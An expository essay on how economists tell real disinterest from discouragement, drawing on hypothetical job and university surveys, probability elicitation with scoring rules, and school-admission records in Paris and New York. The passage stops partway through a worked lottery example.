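Some things are attractive partly because they are hard to get. A climber who refuses a helicopter ride to the summit may still long to reach it on foot. A better test would leave the climb as it is and lower some other barrier, for instance by paying for the climber's travel or training. If a collector wants a stamp because few people own one, printing more would spoil its appeal, but the tester can offer the collector an existing stamp on easy terms without making it less rare.

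A low price can also make people suspicious. Suppose ripe grapes are worth 10 to a fox and sour ones nothing, and he thinks a bunch at the usual price is 90 percent likely to be ripe. At a tenth of that price, he thinks the chance is only 30 percent. His v falls from 9 to 3, although his taste hasn't changed. A tester can reduce this risk by giving the discount an obvious reason unrelated to quality, such as a voucher won in a draw, and by leaving the usual price on display.

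An agent may not believe the offer. If a stranger offers 20-pound notes for 5 pounds each, most people will keep walking, but this doesn't show that they dislike money. If the tester thinks p is 1 and the agent thinks it is 0.1, the limit on v is ten times what the tester calculates. Letting the agent watch somebody else succeed often helps. Asking the agent what chance it thinks it has is more direct, and the tester can use the answer to calculate the right limit.

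These three failures all produce refusals from agents that want the option. Wanting to please the tester produces the opposite error. If the conductor asks the woman in person and has obviously gone to some trouble to reserve her a place, she may accept out of politeness. Having somebody with no stake in the answer make the offer reduces this pressure. The tester can also estimate its effect with a decoy, a second offer that is just as easy to accept but that the tester expects few people to want. If 30 percent accept the decoy and 35 percent accept the real offer, most of the acceptances probably have little to do with the choir.

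### Options that an agent has never tried

Lowering the vine does not help a fox who is mistaken about how much he would enjoy grapes. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2018) study this kind of mistake in *Preference Discovery*. One of the three had always assumed that celeriac was nasty, but liked it when she eventually tried it. She already knew what celeriac was, but she did not know her own taste.

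In their model, an imaginary consumer, Alice, chooses from a random selection of fruits in each period of her life. She can always choose something familiar, such as bread, instead. She has to eat at least a nibble of a fruit to learn how much she likes it. She knows which fruits she has not tried, and she deliberately samples some of them to learn. But each nibble means giving up something else she could have had, and she can use what she learns only for the rest of her life, so she never tries some fruits.

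A simplified example shows why. Suppose bread is worth 2 to Alice. She thinks there is a 10 percent chance that kumquats would be worth 5 to her and a 90 percent chance that they would be worth nothing. If she swaps her bread for a kumquat once, she expects to get 0.5 instead of 2, a loss of 1.5. If she turns out to like kumquats, she gains 3 every time she comes across them afterwards. Before tasting one, she therefore expects to gain 0.3 from each later encounter, so trying one is worthwhile only if there will be more than five later encounters. If kumquats are rarer than that, she sensibly sticks to bread, even if she would have loved them.

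In the full model, Delaney and colleagues find that people are less likely to learn their tastes if they are impatient, dislike risk, have little money or do not have long to live. Goods are more likely to stay untried if they are rare or expensive, must be bought in bulk, or make a bad first impression. Mistakes don't cancel out, because someone who expects too much of a fruit buys it and learns otherwise, while someone who expects too little doesn't buy it and stays wrong. Over a lifetime, people should become more pessimistic about the things they have not tried. Their choices also settle down, but not necessarily on what they would like best, so refusing something consistently for a long time does not prove an informed dislike.

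An online experiment supported nearly every prediction the team could test. Participants' pessimistic errors persisted throughout the experiment, and they didn't try the kinds of goods the model predicted they would leave untried. They also made more mistakes than the model predicts, which suggests that people find it harder to learn their own tastes than Alice does, since she knows exactly how much she likes a fruit after one nibble.

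The obvious remedy is to let Alice try a kumquat without giving up her bread. She then has no reason to refuse unless she thinks she might dislike it. Her choices after the trial show what she wants once she knows what kumquats are like, but not what she wanted before, so a tester who cares about the original refusal needs to record her opinion before the trial. One taste may not be enough, given how much trouble the participants in the experiment had.

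### Asking people to imagine an easier option

Researchers often cannot make an option easier to get. They cannot, for example, hand out university places or jobs just to see who takes them, but they can ask people what they would do if they were offered one.

The reasoning behind such questions is sometimes called *conditional revealed preference*. A claim about what a person wants should predict what she would do both in her present circumstances and in very different ones, such as if she knew more or expected other people to behave differently. For example, a man might give nothing towards the neighbourhood's Christmas fair because he believes nobody else will. If he wants a fair, he should be willing to give if he is sure his neighbours will. If he would still give nothing, that is evidence against the claim that he wants one. Such predictions depend on a good account of everything else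 that affects his behaviour, including his beliefs, so the preference is only one part of the model being tested.

#### Jobs that differ in only a few ways

The jobs people have are poor evidence of the jobs they want, because employers may not offer some jobs to some people, and jobs also differ in ways that are not recorded. If women often work in jobs that allow part-time hours, they may value those hours, those may be the jobs employers offer them, or the jobs may attract them for some other reason.

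Wiswall and Zafar (2016), in *Preference for the Workplace, Investment in Human Capital, and Gender*, dealt with this by using hypothetical jobs. In May 2012 they surveyed 257 undergraduates at New York University and could use the responses of 247. They gave each student 16 scenarios and asked the student to imagine being 30 years old with three job offers in each, which sets p at 1 for every job. In eight scenarios the jobs differed in pay, pay growth, weekly hours, and whether part-time work was possible. In the other eight they differed in pay, the risk of dismissal, bonuses, and the share of men among colleagues in similar positions. The researchers told the students that the jobs were otherwise identical.

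Students gave the percent chance that they would take each job, rather than picking one. This let them express doubt about what they would want at 30 and showed how strongly they leaned towards one job. Wiswall and Zafar used these answers to work out how much pay a student would give up for a feature. For example, if a student is equally likely to take a job at $60,000 without a part-time option and a job at $57,000 with one, the option is worth $3,000 a year to her, or 5 percent of her pay.

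| Feature of the job | Women would give up | Men would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Option of working part-time | 7.3% of pay | 1% |
| Risk of dismissal one percentage point lower | 4% | 0.6% |
| Pay growth one percentage point higher | 0.6% (statistically indistinguishable from zero) | 3.4% |

These are averages, and preferences varied a great deal among women and among men. The men's figures also come from only 86 students. Wiswall and Zafar estimate that the gap between men's and women's expected earnings would be about a quarter smaller if they had the same job preferences. On that estimate, preferences explain some of the gap, but most of it has other causes.

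To make the scenarios believable, the two researchers also kept the pay of the jobs in each one within 30 percent of each other. A student who saw one job at 50,000 dollars and a similar one at 90,000 would suspect some hidden drawback, whatever the instructions said. This is the bargain grapes problem again, and it arises even when the offer is hypothetical.

*Salary, flexibility or career opportunity?* reviews other choice experiments, some of which found that women regard part-time and full-time jobs as equally attractive, while men prefer full-time ones. These findings may conflict less than they seem to with those of Wiswall and Zafar, who asked about the *option* of working part-time. A woman who has no general preference for shorter hours may still pay something to be able to switch to them if she has children or falls ill.

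#### Universities with and without the fees

In *University Choice*, Delavande and Zafar (2019) come closest to asking people about an option when it is hard to get and then when it is easy to get. In 2010 they surveyed 2,149 male students in and around Islamabad and Lahore, Pakistan. About half were at madrassas, which are Islamic religious schools and usually free. The rest were at an Islamic university or one of two private, Western-style universities.

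Each student was asked to assume that the same five institutions had all admitted him. He first ranked the ones he could afford, which the researchers identified by comparing what he said his family could pay each month with what he thought each place would cost. Then he ranked all five on the assumption that financial aid would cover all his expenses. Because all five were now free, ranking one first meant he preferred it to four others on the same terms, which is much more informative than accepting something free.

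Only 43 percent of the students could afford the most selective and expensive university. The share who ranked it first rose from 13 percent with costs to 37 percent without them. Overall, 41 percent of the students changed their first choice when costs were removed.

The averages hide a large difference between groups.

| Where the student was enrolled | Ranked the most selective university first, with costs | Without costs |
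|---|---|---|
| The other Western-style university | 15% | 72% |
| The Islamic university | 9% | 59% |
| A madrassa | 0.3% | 2% |

Most students in all three groups rejected the same university, but for different reasons. For most students at the other Western-style university and many at the Islamic one, the obstacle was money. Most madrassa students did not want to go there even if it was free. On average, they expected to earn about 30,000 rupees a month at age 30 if they graduated from it, compared with 11,000 or 12,000 if they graduated from a madrassa. But they saw only a 36 percent chance that its teaching would fit their ideology, compared with at least 86 percent for the madrassas. Free places still raised the share of madrassa students who ranked the Islamic university first, from 1 to 13 percent.

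Even a free place with guaranteed admission can leave students doubting that they would succeed. The madrassa students put their chance of dropping out of the most selective university at 58 percent on average, and of dropping out of the madrassas at 20 percent or less. An observer might read the 58 percent as a low p that the survey had failed to raise. Delavande and Zafar treat dropping out largely as a choice, so in their model some of the 58 percent reflects how little the students would like being there. Both readings are probably partly true, and asking students why they expected to leave would help to separate them.

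The survey also shows how a statistical model can make poverty look like distaste. Delavande and Zafar re-estimated their model without the data on what students could afford. They treated all five institutions as within everyone's reach and used parents' income as a rough measure of tight budgets. In this version, students from poorer families appeared to dislike the expensive universities. The new estimates also implied that students would give up 32 percent of their earnings at age 30, rather than 26 percent, to make it two percentage points likelier that the teaching would fit their ideology. Both figures are surprisingly large because expected earnings had little influence on students' choices in the model, and it may be unwise to rely on their exact size. But the error is in the direction we would expect from the rule for trying. If a model assumes that a student could have gone to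 a university that leads to well-paid work, and leaves out the fees, it will attribute his not going to his tastes.

#### Do people do what they say they would?

No one in the Pakistani survey received a free place. Delavande and Zafar checked the answers by estimating preferences from the rankings with costs and using them to predict the rankings without costs. The model predicted that the share putting the most selective university first would rise from 13 percent to 29 percent, and it rose to 37 percent. For the Islamic university, the model predicted 20 percent, against 15 percent in the survey. They regard this as a good fit, and the model does capture most of the shift toward the most selective university. But the test compares two sets of hypothetical answers that the same students gave on the same day. It shows that the answers are consistent with each other, though students could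 be consistently wrong about what they would do. An experiment that guaranteed real applicants free tuition, which belongs with the evidence from college applications, is a better check on how much fees matter.

Other research offers some evidence from real choices. Delavande and Zafar cite a 2017 study by Alexandre Mas and Amanda Pallais, in which hypothetical and real choices gave similar estimates of how much people value alternative working arrangements. Wiswall and Zafar followed up some of their own students about four years later. Those who had shown a strong preference for flexible hours in the survey were more likely to be in jobs that offered them, and the same held for several other job features. This is encouraging, because four years is a long time and the students had nothing to gain by matching their earlier answers. But it cannot confirm that the percentages are right because,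 as Wiswall and Zafar point out, the graduates' jobs also depended on what employers offered.

A better comparison would use a real choice in which employers had no say. The French system for assigning young doctors to specialties comes close, because hospitals don't choose the doctors. Amer-Mestre, Charpin and colleagues (2024) found that men and women with the same specialties open to them still chose very differently, with women taking ones that paid less but demanded less time. Employers turning women away cannot explain that difference. The team also surveyed prospective residents about hypothetical jobs just before they made their real choice, when such questions were about as realistic as they can be.

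Delavande and Zafar say that hypothetical questions work best when the scenario is realistic and relevant to the person answering. A student who has recently chosen a university, for example, has already thought about the alternatives. Younger people may answer better than expected, since Lordan and Pischke (2020) found that high-school students chose among imaginary jobs much as adults did. But the resemblance could also mean that the students had absorbed common opinions about which jobs suit whom.

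The method is weakest for a fox who only says that the grapes are sour. He can easily keep up the pretence in a survey, whereas grapes within reach would tempt him to drop it. Anonymity should help, and the Pakistani students filled in anonymous questionnaires. They also showed little sign of having talked themselves into liking the institutions where they had ended up. Even with costs included, 27 percent put another institution first, and the figure was almost the same, 25 percent, among those beyond their first year. If students gradually came to prefer whatever they had, the second figure should have been clearly lower. However, they may have done most of their adjusting before they enrolled.

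People can also answer honestly but be wrong about their future preferences. The forum post *preference conditional on circumstances and past preference* describes someone who wants apples today and wrongly believes she will still want them tomorrow, when she will want oranges. If a researcher asks her today which fruit to deliver tomorrow, she will say apples. The post treats this as a strong reason to assess preferences over time rather than at a single moment. For a student who says he would take a free university place, that would mean asking him again when the fees are due.

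## Measuring what the agent believes about its chances

An observer who can't change the agent's chances can try to find out what the agent believes they are. Once the observer knows p and c, the agent's ordinary decisions put limits on v. Suppose a student sees many scholarships advertised, all worth the same, and each application takes her a day. She applies when she thinks her chance is 10 percent or better, and doesn't when she thinks it is 5 percent or less. A scholarship is then worth between 10 and 20 days' work to her.

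This works only with the student's own estimate of p. If 40 percent of applicants like her win the scholarships she doesn't apply for, an observer who used that figure would conclude that a scholarship is worth at most two and a half days' work to her.

### Why ask instead of assuming

Like this observer, economists have usually assumed *rational expectations*, meaning that people know the true odds, and attributed whatever is left unexplained to preferences. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, argues that they should instead ask people what probabilities they assign.

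One of Manski's examples is the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to share a sum of money with a responder, and neither gets anything if the responder refuses. Proposers often offer half, which experimenters have taken as evidence that people care about fairness. But a proposer who cares only about his own money may also offer half if he expects lower offers to be refused. Suppose he has 10 dollars and is sure that the responder would accept 5, but thinks the chance of acceptance is 4 in 6 for an offer of 4 dollars and 3 in 7 for an offer of 3. Offering 3 would give him a 3 in 7 chance of keeping 7 dollars, or 3 dollars on average. Offering 4 would earn him 4 on average, and offering 5 earns him 5 for certain, so he offers half. Manski combines two sets of preferences with three sets of beliefs and finds that four of the six resulting proposers offer an even split.

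He also thinks it implausible that people generally know the odds. Labour economists disagree about how much schooling raises earnings, even with large data sets and years of training. A teenager deciding whether to stay at school faces the same problem with less information. She can see what her cousin earns after leaving at 16, but not what the cousin would have earned by staying. If teenagers ignore their own ability when they predict their earnings, a researcher who assumes they take it into account may conclude that they don't care about earnings.

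Economists long avoided asking people what they believed about their chances, because they relied on behaviour and distrusted what people said. Manski looked for evidence to support this distrust and found very little.

### Asking for a percentage

The simplest method is to ask, "What is the percent chance that you would get a place if you applied?" Surveys of parents choosing schools have included questions like this.

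A number is more useful than a phrase such as "fairly likely", because different people use the same phrase for different chances. Before the American presidential election of 2000, Manski had an interviewer ask 50 people in Evanston, Illinois, whether they would vote, first in words and then in percentages. Of the ten who said they would "probably" vote, one put the chance at 40 percent and six put it at 100. People answer percentage questions as readily as verbal ones and use the whole scale, mostly rounding to the nearest 5, although researchers used to worry that they would refuse or would only ever say 0, 50 or 100.

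The words "if you applied" are essential. Someone who doesn't intend to apply should say zero if asked only for her chance of getting a place, however good her chances would be if she applied. "Suppose you had decided to apply" is also risky, because she may imagine herself as the kind of person who would decide that, someone more confident or better qualified. Manski and a colleague met this problem when they asked students what they would earn with and without a degree. They deliberately gave no reason why a student might have ended up with or without one, and they were still not certain that the students had understood.

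### Paying for an accurate answer

Nothing happens to people who answer a plain question carelessly or dishonestly. A *scoring rule* pays them according to how close their stated probability comes to what actually happens. The *quadratic* scoring rule takes the square of the error off a fixed prize. If the agent reports r, then as a share of the prize it receives

1 − (1 − r)² if it succeeds, and 1 − r² if it fails.

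An agent whose true belief is p therefore expects

p × [1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p) × (1 − r²).

Multiplying this out gives 1 − p + 2pr − r², which is the same as

1 − p × (1 − p) − (r − p)².

The agent controls only the last term, which is never positive and is zero when r = p. So an agent that wants the highest average payment does best by reporting exactly what it believes. But it doesn't lose much by lying, since a report that differs from its belief by 0.1 reduces its average payment by 0.01 of the prize.

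The proof assumes that the agent is risk-neutral, so it cares only about the average payment. A cautious agent would accept a lower average to avoid a very small payment, which it can do by moving its report towards 0.5, where it receives 0.75 of the prize whatever happens. The *binarized* scoring rule avoids this problem by using the same formulas to set the agent's chance of winning a fixed prize. An agent that wants the best chance of winning should then tell the truth, whatever its attitude to risk.

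Scoring rules are awkward to use when an agent refuses to try, because they compare a report with an outcome, and a fox who doesn't jump produces no outcome. A tester could collect everyone's reports first, then pay a few randomly chosen agents to make the attempt and score only their reports. This works only if those agents don't fail on purpose, since a fox could collect the whole prize by reporting a zero chance of success and then deliberately missing.

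### Matching the attempt with a lottery

A third method is to find the *matching probability*. The tester lets the fox choose between two ways to win the same prize, say a piece of cheese. He can try for the grapes and win the prize if he reaches them, or he can take a lottery ticket that wins it with chance q. If he prefers the ticket at q = 0.3 and the attempt at q = 0.1, the tester tries values in between until the fox is indifferent. If that happens at q = 0.2, the tester takes the fox's p to be 0.2.

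The fox's attitude to risk doesn't matter here, because both options lead to either the cheese or nothing, so he only has to pick whichever is more likely to get him the cheese. He never gains by missing, which makes this method safer than a scoring rule when success depends on effort. He may still try harder than he would have for the grapes alone, so the cheese should be small.

### When success changes what the prize is worth

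Leonard Savage showed in 1954 how to separate an agent's beliefs from its values using only its ranking of possible actions. If the ranking is complete and meets certain consistency conditions, the agent acts as if it gave each state of the world a probability and each outcome a value, then chose the action with the highest expected value. The probabilities come from comparing bets with the same prize. If the fox prefers winning a cheese if it rains to winning it if he reaches the grapes, he presumably thinks rain is more likely. Finer and finer comparisons of this kind turn the ranking of likelihoods into numerical probabilities. As Manski points out, an agent can meet Savage's conditions and still hold badly mistaken beliefs.

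This method assumes the prize is worth the same to the agent whichever event occurs. Suppose a student believes she has a 0.2 chance of getting into a university in an expensive city, and the tester's prize is 100 pounds. If she gets in, she will be short of money, so the prize will be worth twice as much to her as if she doesn't (2 instead of 1).

- A bet on getting in is worth 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 to her.
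- An independent lottery ticket with chance q pays out equally often in both cases, so it is worth q × (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1) = q × (0.4 + 0.8).

She is indifferent when q = 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.8) = 0.33. The tester records a belief of 0.33, though she believes 0.2 and has made no mistake.

More bets of the same kind won't expose the error. Her choices depend only on probability multiplied by value, and these products are in the ratio 0.4 to 0.8. Someone who put the chance at one third and valued money equally in both cases would have the same ratio, and so would make the same choices. Savage's theory picks out the second description because it assumes that values don't vary with the state of the world, which is another assumption we can't check from behaviour.

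The error also distorts the tester's estimate of how much she wants a place. Suppose applying costs her c = 2 and she values a place at v = 8. Her expected gain is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, which is less than the cost, so she doesn't apply. A tester who used the correct p would infer from this that v is at most 10. A tester who uses 0.33 puts the limit at about 6, below the true value of 8.

The error can also go the other way. Köszegi and Rabin note that an investor with savings in shares will be poorer if the market falls, and so will probably need money more. Bets on a fall therefore appeal to her more than her beliefs alone would justify, which makes her look more pessimistic than she is.

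Scoring rules have the same weakness, and the quadratic rule would also lead the student to report 0.33. Asking her directly avoids this problem, because her answer doesn't affect what she is paid. A tester who wants to use payments should choose a prize whose value to the person hardly depends on whether she succeeds. Köszegi and Rabin suggest retirement savings for a related purpose, since they are far removed from the person's present circumstances.

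### Using bets to find mistakes

If this assumption is reasonable, bets can show that someone has a false belief, and knowing that belief makes it possible to work out what the person wants. Köszegi and Rabin propose three steps. The researcher first assumes just enough about preferences for bets to reveal beliefs, usually little more than that the person likes money. The researcher then compares those beliefs with the true odds. If the two differ, the last step is to look for a theory of the mistake that also explains the person's behaviour elsewhere.

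A proposed test for the gambler's fallacy uses unequal bets on a fair coin. A correct bet on heads wins a dollar with probability 0.55, and a correct bet on tails wins a dollar with probability 0.45. Someone who bets on tails after a run of heads is accepting worse terms, presumably because she thinks tails is more likely.

A more serious case is small investors who trade so often that fees take much of their returns. They may enjoy trading enough to pay for it, or they may overrate the shares they buy. Köszegi and Rabin suggest getting them to bet on whether the shares they have just bought will beat others. If they bet that the shares will, a mistaken belief is the more likely reason for their frequent trading.

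The same steps apply to refusals. Suppose a student's bets show that she gives herself a 5 percent chance of admission, when half the applicants with her record get in. She may want a place badly even though she doesn't apply. Telling her the admission figures would then be easy and useful.

Bets are a less reliable measure of beliefs when people can influence the result. Köszegi and Rabin imagine someone who bets that she will exercise tomorrow and then watches television instead. She may have overestimated her self-control, or she may have known she might give in and placed the bet to give herself a reason to exercise. They admit they have found no way to measure beliefs in cases like this, where the person's choice is not fully predictable. An applicant who bets on her own success may likewise be trying to make herself work.

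### Do people report what they believe?

People's answers to direct questions about their chances often track what happens. In a large American survey in 1992, people in their fifties and early sixties estimated their chance of living to 75. Those who died within two years had given an average of 45 percent, and the survivors 65 percent. In another survey, which Manski helped to run, people put their chance of being without health insurance a year later at 15 or 16 percent, and 13 to 15 percent of the next year's sample were without it. But the same people put their chance of being burgled at 16 or 17 percent, when the true rate was 3 to 5 percent. American 15- and 16-year-olds gave themselves, on average, a 20 percent chance of dying before they turned 20, though the actual figure was 0.4 percent.

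These comparisons test whether people's beliefs about the world are accurate, but an observer interpreting a refusal needs to know whether people report what they actually believe. Someone who expects burglars will buy locks even if that belief is wrong.

*Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) tested this by telling students the chance that a red urn rather than a blue one had been selected, for example 8 in 10, and asking them to report it. The binarized scoring rule determined each student's chance of winning 8 dollars. The following table gives the chances of winning for a student who knows that the chance of red is 0.8.

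| Report | Chance of winning if red | If blue | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (true) | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

All the students learned that accurate reports gave them the best chance of winning. One group of 60 could also see the chances in the middle two columns for any report they were considering, while another group of 60 saw no figures.

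The figures made people less truthful. Students who saw them gave false reports 41.5 percent of the time, compared with 21.7 percent for students who did not. Only 15 percent of those who saw the figures were truthful in all ten rounds, compared with 50 percent of those who did not. When the true chance was something other than 50 percent, false reports from students who saw the figures tended to move towards 50 percent. A third group started without the figures but learned after each round what chance of winning their report had given them. The share of false reports in this group rose from 21.7 percent in the first two rounds to 34.2 percent in the last two.

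The table suggests why. Reporting 0.7 instead of 0.8 lowers the overall chance of winning by only one percentage point, and it raises the chance of winning in the bad case from 36 to 51 percent. Some students probably wanted that protection, and others may not have seen how to combine the two columns. When Danz and colleagues provided a calculator that combined them, false reports fell only to 32.5 percent.

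A pull towards 50 percent is a particular problem for the study of sour grapes because it makes discouraged agents seem more confident than they are. If a fox believes his chance is 0.1 but reports 0.3, and he declines a jump that takes 2 units of effort, the tester will put the upper limit on v at 6.7 when it should be 20. The tester may then greatly underestimate how much the fox wants the grapes.

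Danz and colleagues showed that this can change a study's findings. They repeated a well-known experiment in which men chose to compete in a tournament more often than women who performed equally well. When participants saw no figures for the scoring rule, men were more confident of winning, and adjusting for confidence reduced the gap in entry from 26 percentage points to 15. When participants saw the figures, their reports showed no clear gap in confidence, and adjusting for reported confidence moved the gap in entry only from 36 points to 38. A researcher with only the second set of reports would have attributed the gap to women's dislike of competition, even though it partly reflected their doubts about winning. The replication had only 142 participants, so the sizes of the gaps are uncertain.

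Other payment rules have not done much better. Explaining the quadratic rule raised false reports from 25.6 to 39.2 percent. In a conference talk, *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, Sun (2022) reported that revealing the incentives also increased false reports under a mechanism based on matching probabilities, and attributed the increase to misunderstanding. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) review such experiments in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* and conclude that the most popular methods discourage honest answers.

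One response is to tell people that honest answers pay best, without explaining how the payment is calculated. This worked better in the urn experiment, where only one of the 60 students who weren't given the figures asked for the details afterwards. Danz and colleagues are uneasy about it, since the incentives are supposed to make people honest. They suggest asking for less precise answers, so that the reward for a correct one can be simpler and larger.

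Rough questions suit refusals well, because a limit on v requires only a lower limit on p. If a fox credibly says that his chance was at least 0.2, the resulting limit on v holds whether he meant 0.23 or 0.27. Rough questions may also be closer to how people think. *Survey Measurement of Probabilistic Macroeconomic Expectations*, a later review, describes work questioning whether people have well-defined probabilities, and Manski had already suggested letting them answer with a range.

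### Beliefs that people state after refusing

All these methods are more trustworthy when used before the agent declines an option than after. A man who did not apply for a promotion may later say that he had no chance. He may have believed this at the time, or he may have thought his chances were reasonable but not wanted the job enough to apply, and now say he had no chance because this is easier to admit.

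If he gave himself an even chance but later claims, as an excuse, that it was 5 percent, an observer who believes him will put the limit on v ten times too high.

A bet can help expose an excuse he doesn't believe. The tester could ask the people who decide promotions to judge his record as if he had applied, and offer him a choice between 100 pounds if they would have promoted him and a ticket with a 20 percent chance of 100 pounds. If he thinks he had a 5 percent chance of promotion, he should take the ticket. If he bets on himself instead, he probably thinks his chances were better than he says. Learning that he would have been promoted might make him feel richer or poorer, but here that is unlikely to change the value of 100 pounds to him by much.

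A bet can't detect an excuse that he has come to believe. He may have decided against applying because he liked his present job, and only afterwards persuaded himself that he would have been turned down. He would now take the ticket sincerely, though this belief played no part in his decision. So the tester should look for evidence of what he believed earlier, such as a message to a friend written before the deadline. In a planned study, researchers can ask everyone about their chances before anyone has to decide. The tester can also ask what chance he would give a colleague with the same record. If he says 50 percent for the colleague and 5 percent for himself, he should be able to point to a difference between them.

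## Working from real records: school and college applications

Researchers often have only a record of what people applied for. By the time they see it, they can't improve anyone's chances or ask what people believed beforehand. School admissions are a good test of how much such a record can show, because many authorities ask families to rank schools and then allocate places by fixed rules. The results also show which schools each pupil could have got into.

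### How a list of schools turns into a place

Boston, New York, Paris and many other places use versions of *deferred acceptance*, a procedure that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Suppose three schools have one seat each and all rank applicants by the same exam.

| Pupil | Exam score | True order of preference |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90 | North, South, East |
| Ben | 70 | North, South, East |
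| Cleo | 50 | South, North, East |

If all three submit their true rankings, the procedure takes four rounds.

1. Each pupil applies to her or his first choice. North keeps Ana for now and rejects Ben. South keeps Cleo for now.
2. Ben applies to South, which keeps him and rejects Cleo, because he has the higher score.
3. Cleo applies to North, which rejects her because it already has Ana.
4. Cleo applies to East, which has a place. No school has anyone left to reject, so all the places become final.

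Schools make no final offers until the end, so a pupil never loses a place by asking for a better one first. Ben, for example, got South even though Cleo had asked for it before him. Economists call the procedure *strategy-proof* because, if pupils can list as many schools as they like, none can get a better place by misreporting what they want.

However, some untruthful lists do no harm either. If Cleo knows her score and last year's entry marks, she can see that North and South are out of reach. If she lists only East, she gets it in the first round, and Ana and Ben get the same places as before. Fack, Grenet and He (2019), in *Beyond Truth-Telling*, call this "skipping the impossible". However much Cleo wants to go to South, her p for it is almost zero, so the effort of researching the school or the prospect of a rejection letter is enough to put her off listing it.

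Ana can shorten her list too. She is sure of North, so it makes no difference whether she lists anything below it.

### Mistaking low expectations for low interest

East is the school Cleo likes least, but anyone who took her one-line list at face value would conclude that it is her favourite. Researchers know that few pupils list every school, so they usually make a weaker assumption, *weak truth-telling*. Under this assumption, pupils list their favourite schools in the right order and leave out only schools they like less than those they list. Cleo's list violates even this assumption, because she left out schools she prefers to East.

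Such errors don't cancel out, because the pupils who skip selective schools are mostly those with poor chances of admission. Suppose half of rich pupils and half of poor pupils would like to attend a selective school, but 80 percent of the rich pupils and only 20 percent of the poor ones have the marks for it. If pupils list the school only when they want it and can get in, and wanting it is unrelated to marks, 40 percent of rich pupils and 10 percent of poor pupils list it. A researcher who trusts the lists would conclude that rich pupils are four times as likely to want the school, and would expect few poor pupils to come if it dropped its entry exam. Che, Hahm and He (2024), in *Leveraging Uncertainties to Infer Preferences*, warn of this mistake about disadvantaged pupils and elite schools.

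Fack and colleagues measured how large the error could be by running a simulation in which they set the true preferences themselves. In one version, 500 pupils could list up to four of six schools, and only 39 percent satisfied weak truth-telling. The true appeal of one popular school, compared with a baseline school, was 2.5, but an analyst who trusted the lists would have estimated it at 0.23.

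Real applicants also submit lists that cannot be truthful. Che and colleagues cite a study of postgraduate psychology programmes in Israel, where applicants could apply separately for the same place with and without a scholarship. About 19 percent either left out a scholarship place or ranked it below the unfunded one. Hardly any of them can have preferred to go without the money, and some presumably thought they wouldn't get it.

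### Comparing only the schools within reach

Fack and colleagues propose a weaker assumption called *stability*, which concerns where pupils end up, not what they list. Each school's cutoff is the lowest score among the pupils it admitted, or zero if it had places left. A school is feasible for a pupil whose score reaches its cutoff. Stability means that every pupil ends up at her favourite feasible school.

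In the example, the cutoffs are 90 for North, 70 for South and 50 for East. All three schools were feasible for Ana, so she must prefer North to the other two. South and East were feasible for Ben, so he prefers South to East. Only East was feasible for Cleo, so her place there doesn't show what she likes. This gives three of the nine possible comparisons, all of them correct. They would be the same whether or not Cleo had listed South.

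The team tried this on 1,590 pupils who applied to the 11 academic high schools in southern Paris for 2013. Pupils could list up to eight schools. The authority ranked pupils by their marks for the year, on a scale from 400 to 600 points, and gave low-income pupils 300 extra points, which put them ahead of everyone else in the district.

For each of the four most selective schools, almost every pupil with marks above the cutoff listed the school, and below the cutoff the share fell quickly as marks dropped. Pupils with better marks may well be keener on selective schools, but it would be odd for their keenness to level off at each school's cutoff. The pattern also held when Fack and colleagues allowed for distance and for results in a national exam that played no part in admissions. They had no data on what pupils believed, but pupils could have predicted the cutoffs, which had barely moved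 since the previous year. Even so, 54 percent of pupils had at least one school that proved to be out of reach among their top two choices.

The next table shows how the estimates for three schools depend on the assumption. Each figure is roughly how many extra kilometres a pupil with average marks and a less privileged background would travel to attend that school rather than the district's weakest one. The last column combines stability with the assumption that pupils put the schools they list in the right order.

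| School | Weak truth-telling | Stability | Stability and order of listed schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| School 8 (small, good at maths) | 1.59 | 4.46 | 4.27 |
| School 10 (large, selective) | 7.84 | 7.25 | 6.44 |
| School 11 (best results) | 5.35 | 7.28 | 5.61 |

If the lists were truthful, this pupil would travel about 2.5 kilometres further for School 10 than for School 11. Assuming stability instead, the two schools are equally attractive. In the last column School 10 is ahead again, but by only 0.8 kilometres, and the margins of error are wide. So the lists probably understate the appeal of School 11, though it is hard to tell by how much.

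School 8, by contrast, had a cutoff low enough for about three-quarters of applicants, yet 61 percent left it off their lists, so most of them can't have left it off because they were unable to get in. Many may, like Ana, have expected a place at a school they liked better.

If the lists were truthful, the estimates in the first two columns should differ only by chance. Fack and colleagues found a difference that chance would produce less than 1 percent of the time. They found no significant conflict between stability and the order of the schools that pupils listed. Both tests assume that the team's statistical model of preferences is right, so neither is conclusive. But the estimates based on stability also predicted the correct school for 38 percent of pupils, compared with 22 percent for the estimates that assume truthful lists.

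We still can't infer from stability what Cleo thinks of South. Researchers have to estimate it from pupils with similar exam results, backgrounds and addresses who could have got in. This works only if such pupils have similar tastes whether their priority is high or low, and if being shut out of a school hasn't changed what Cleo wants. The Paris bonus should help, because it put every school within reach of some pupils with modest marks, though only those from poor families.

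### When a lottery decides who gets in

Stability also requires pupils to have a good idea of where they would get in. In New York, many schools sort applicants into a few broad groups and break ties by lottery, so a pupil can't know in advance which schools would admit her.

Che and colleagues make use of this uncertainty. If Cleo had a 30 percent chance of winning a place at South, she would give up 0.3 × v on average by leaving it off her list, which is a lot if she badly wants to go. Leaving it off would then be much better evidence that she doesn't.

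They first rerun the lottery many times on a computer, using the lists that pupils submitted. For each run, they note which schools were feasible for a pupil and which one she got, and assume that she prefers it to the other feasible schools. They then combine these comparisons, so that a pupil who prefers A to D and D to E must also prefer A to E.

In one of their examples (schools relabelled here), a pupil lists A, B, C and D in that order and leaves out E and F.

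| Feasible schools | Chance | School she gets | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 40% | A | A is better than B |
| D, E | 30% | D | D is better than E |
| C, D, E | 25% | C | C is better than D and E |
| A, D | 5% | A | A is better than D |

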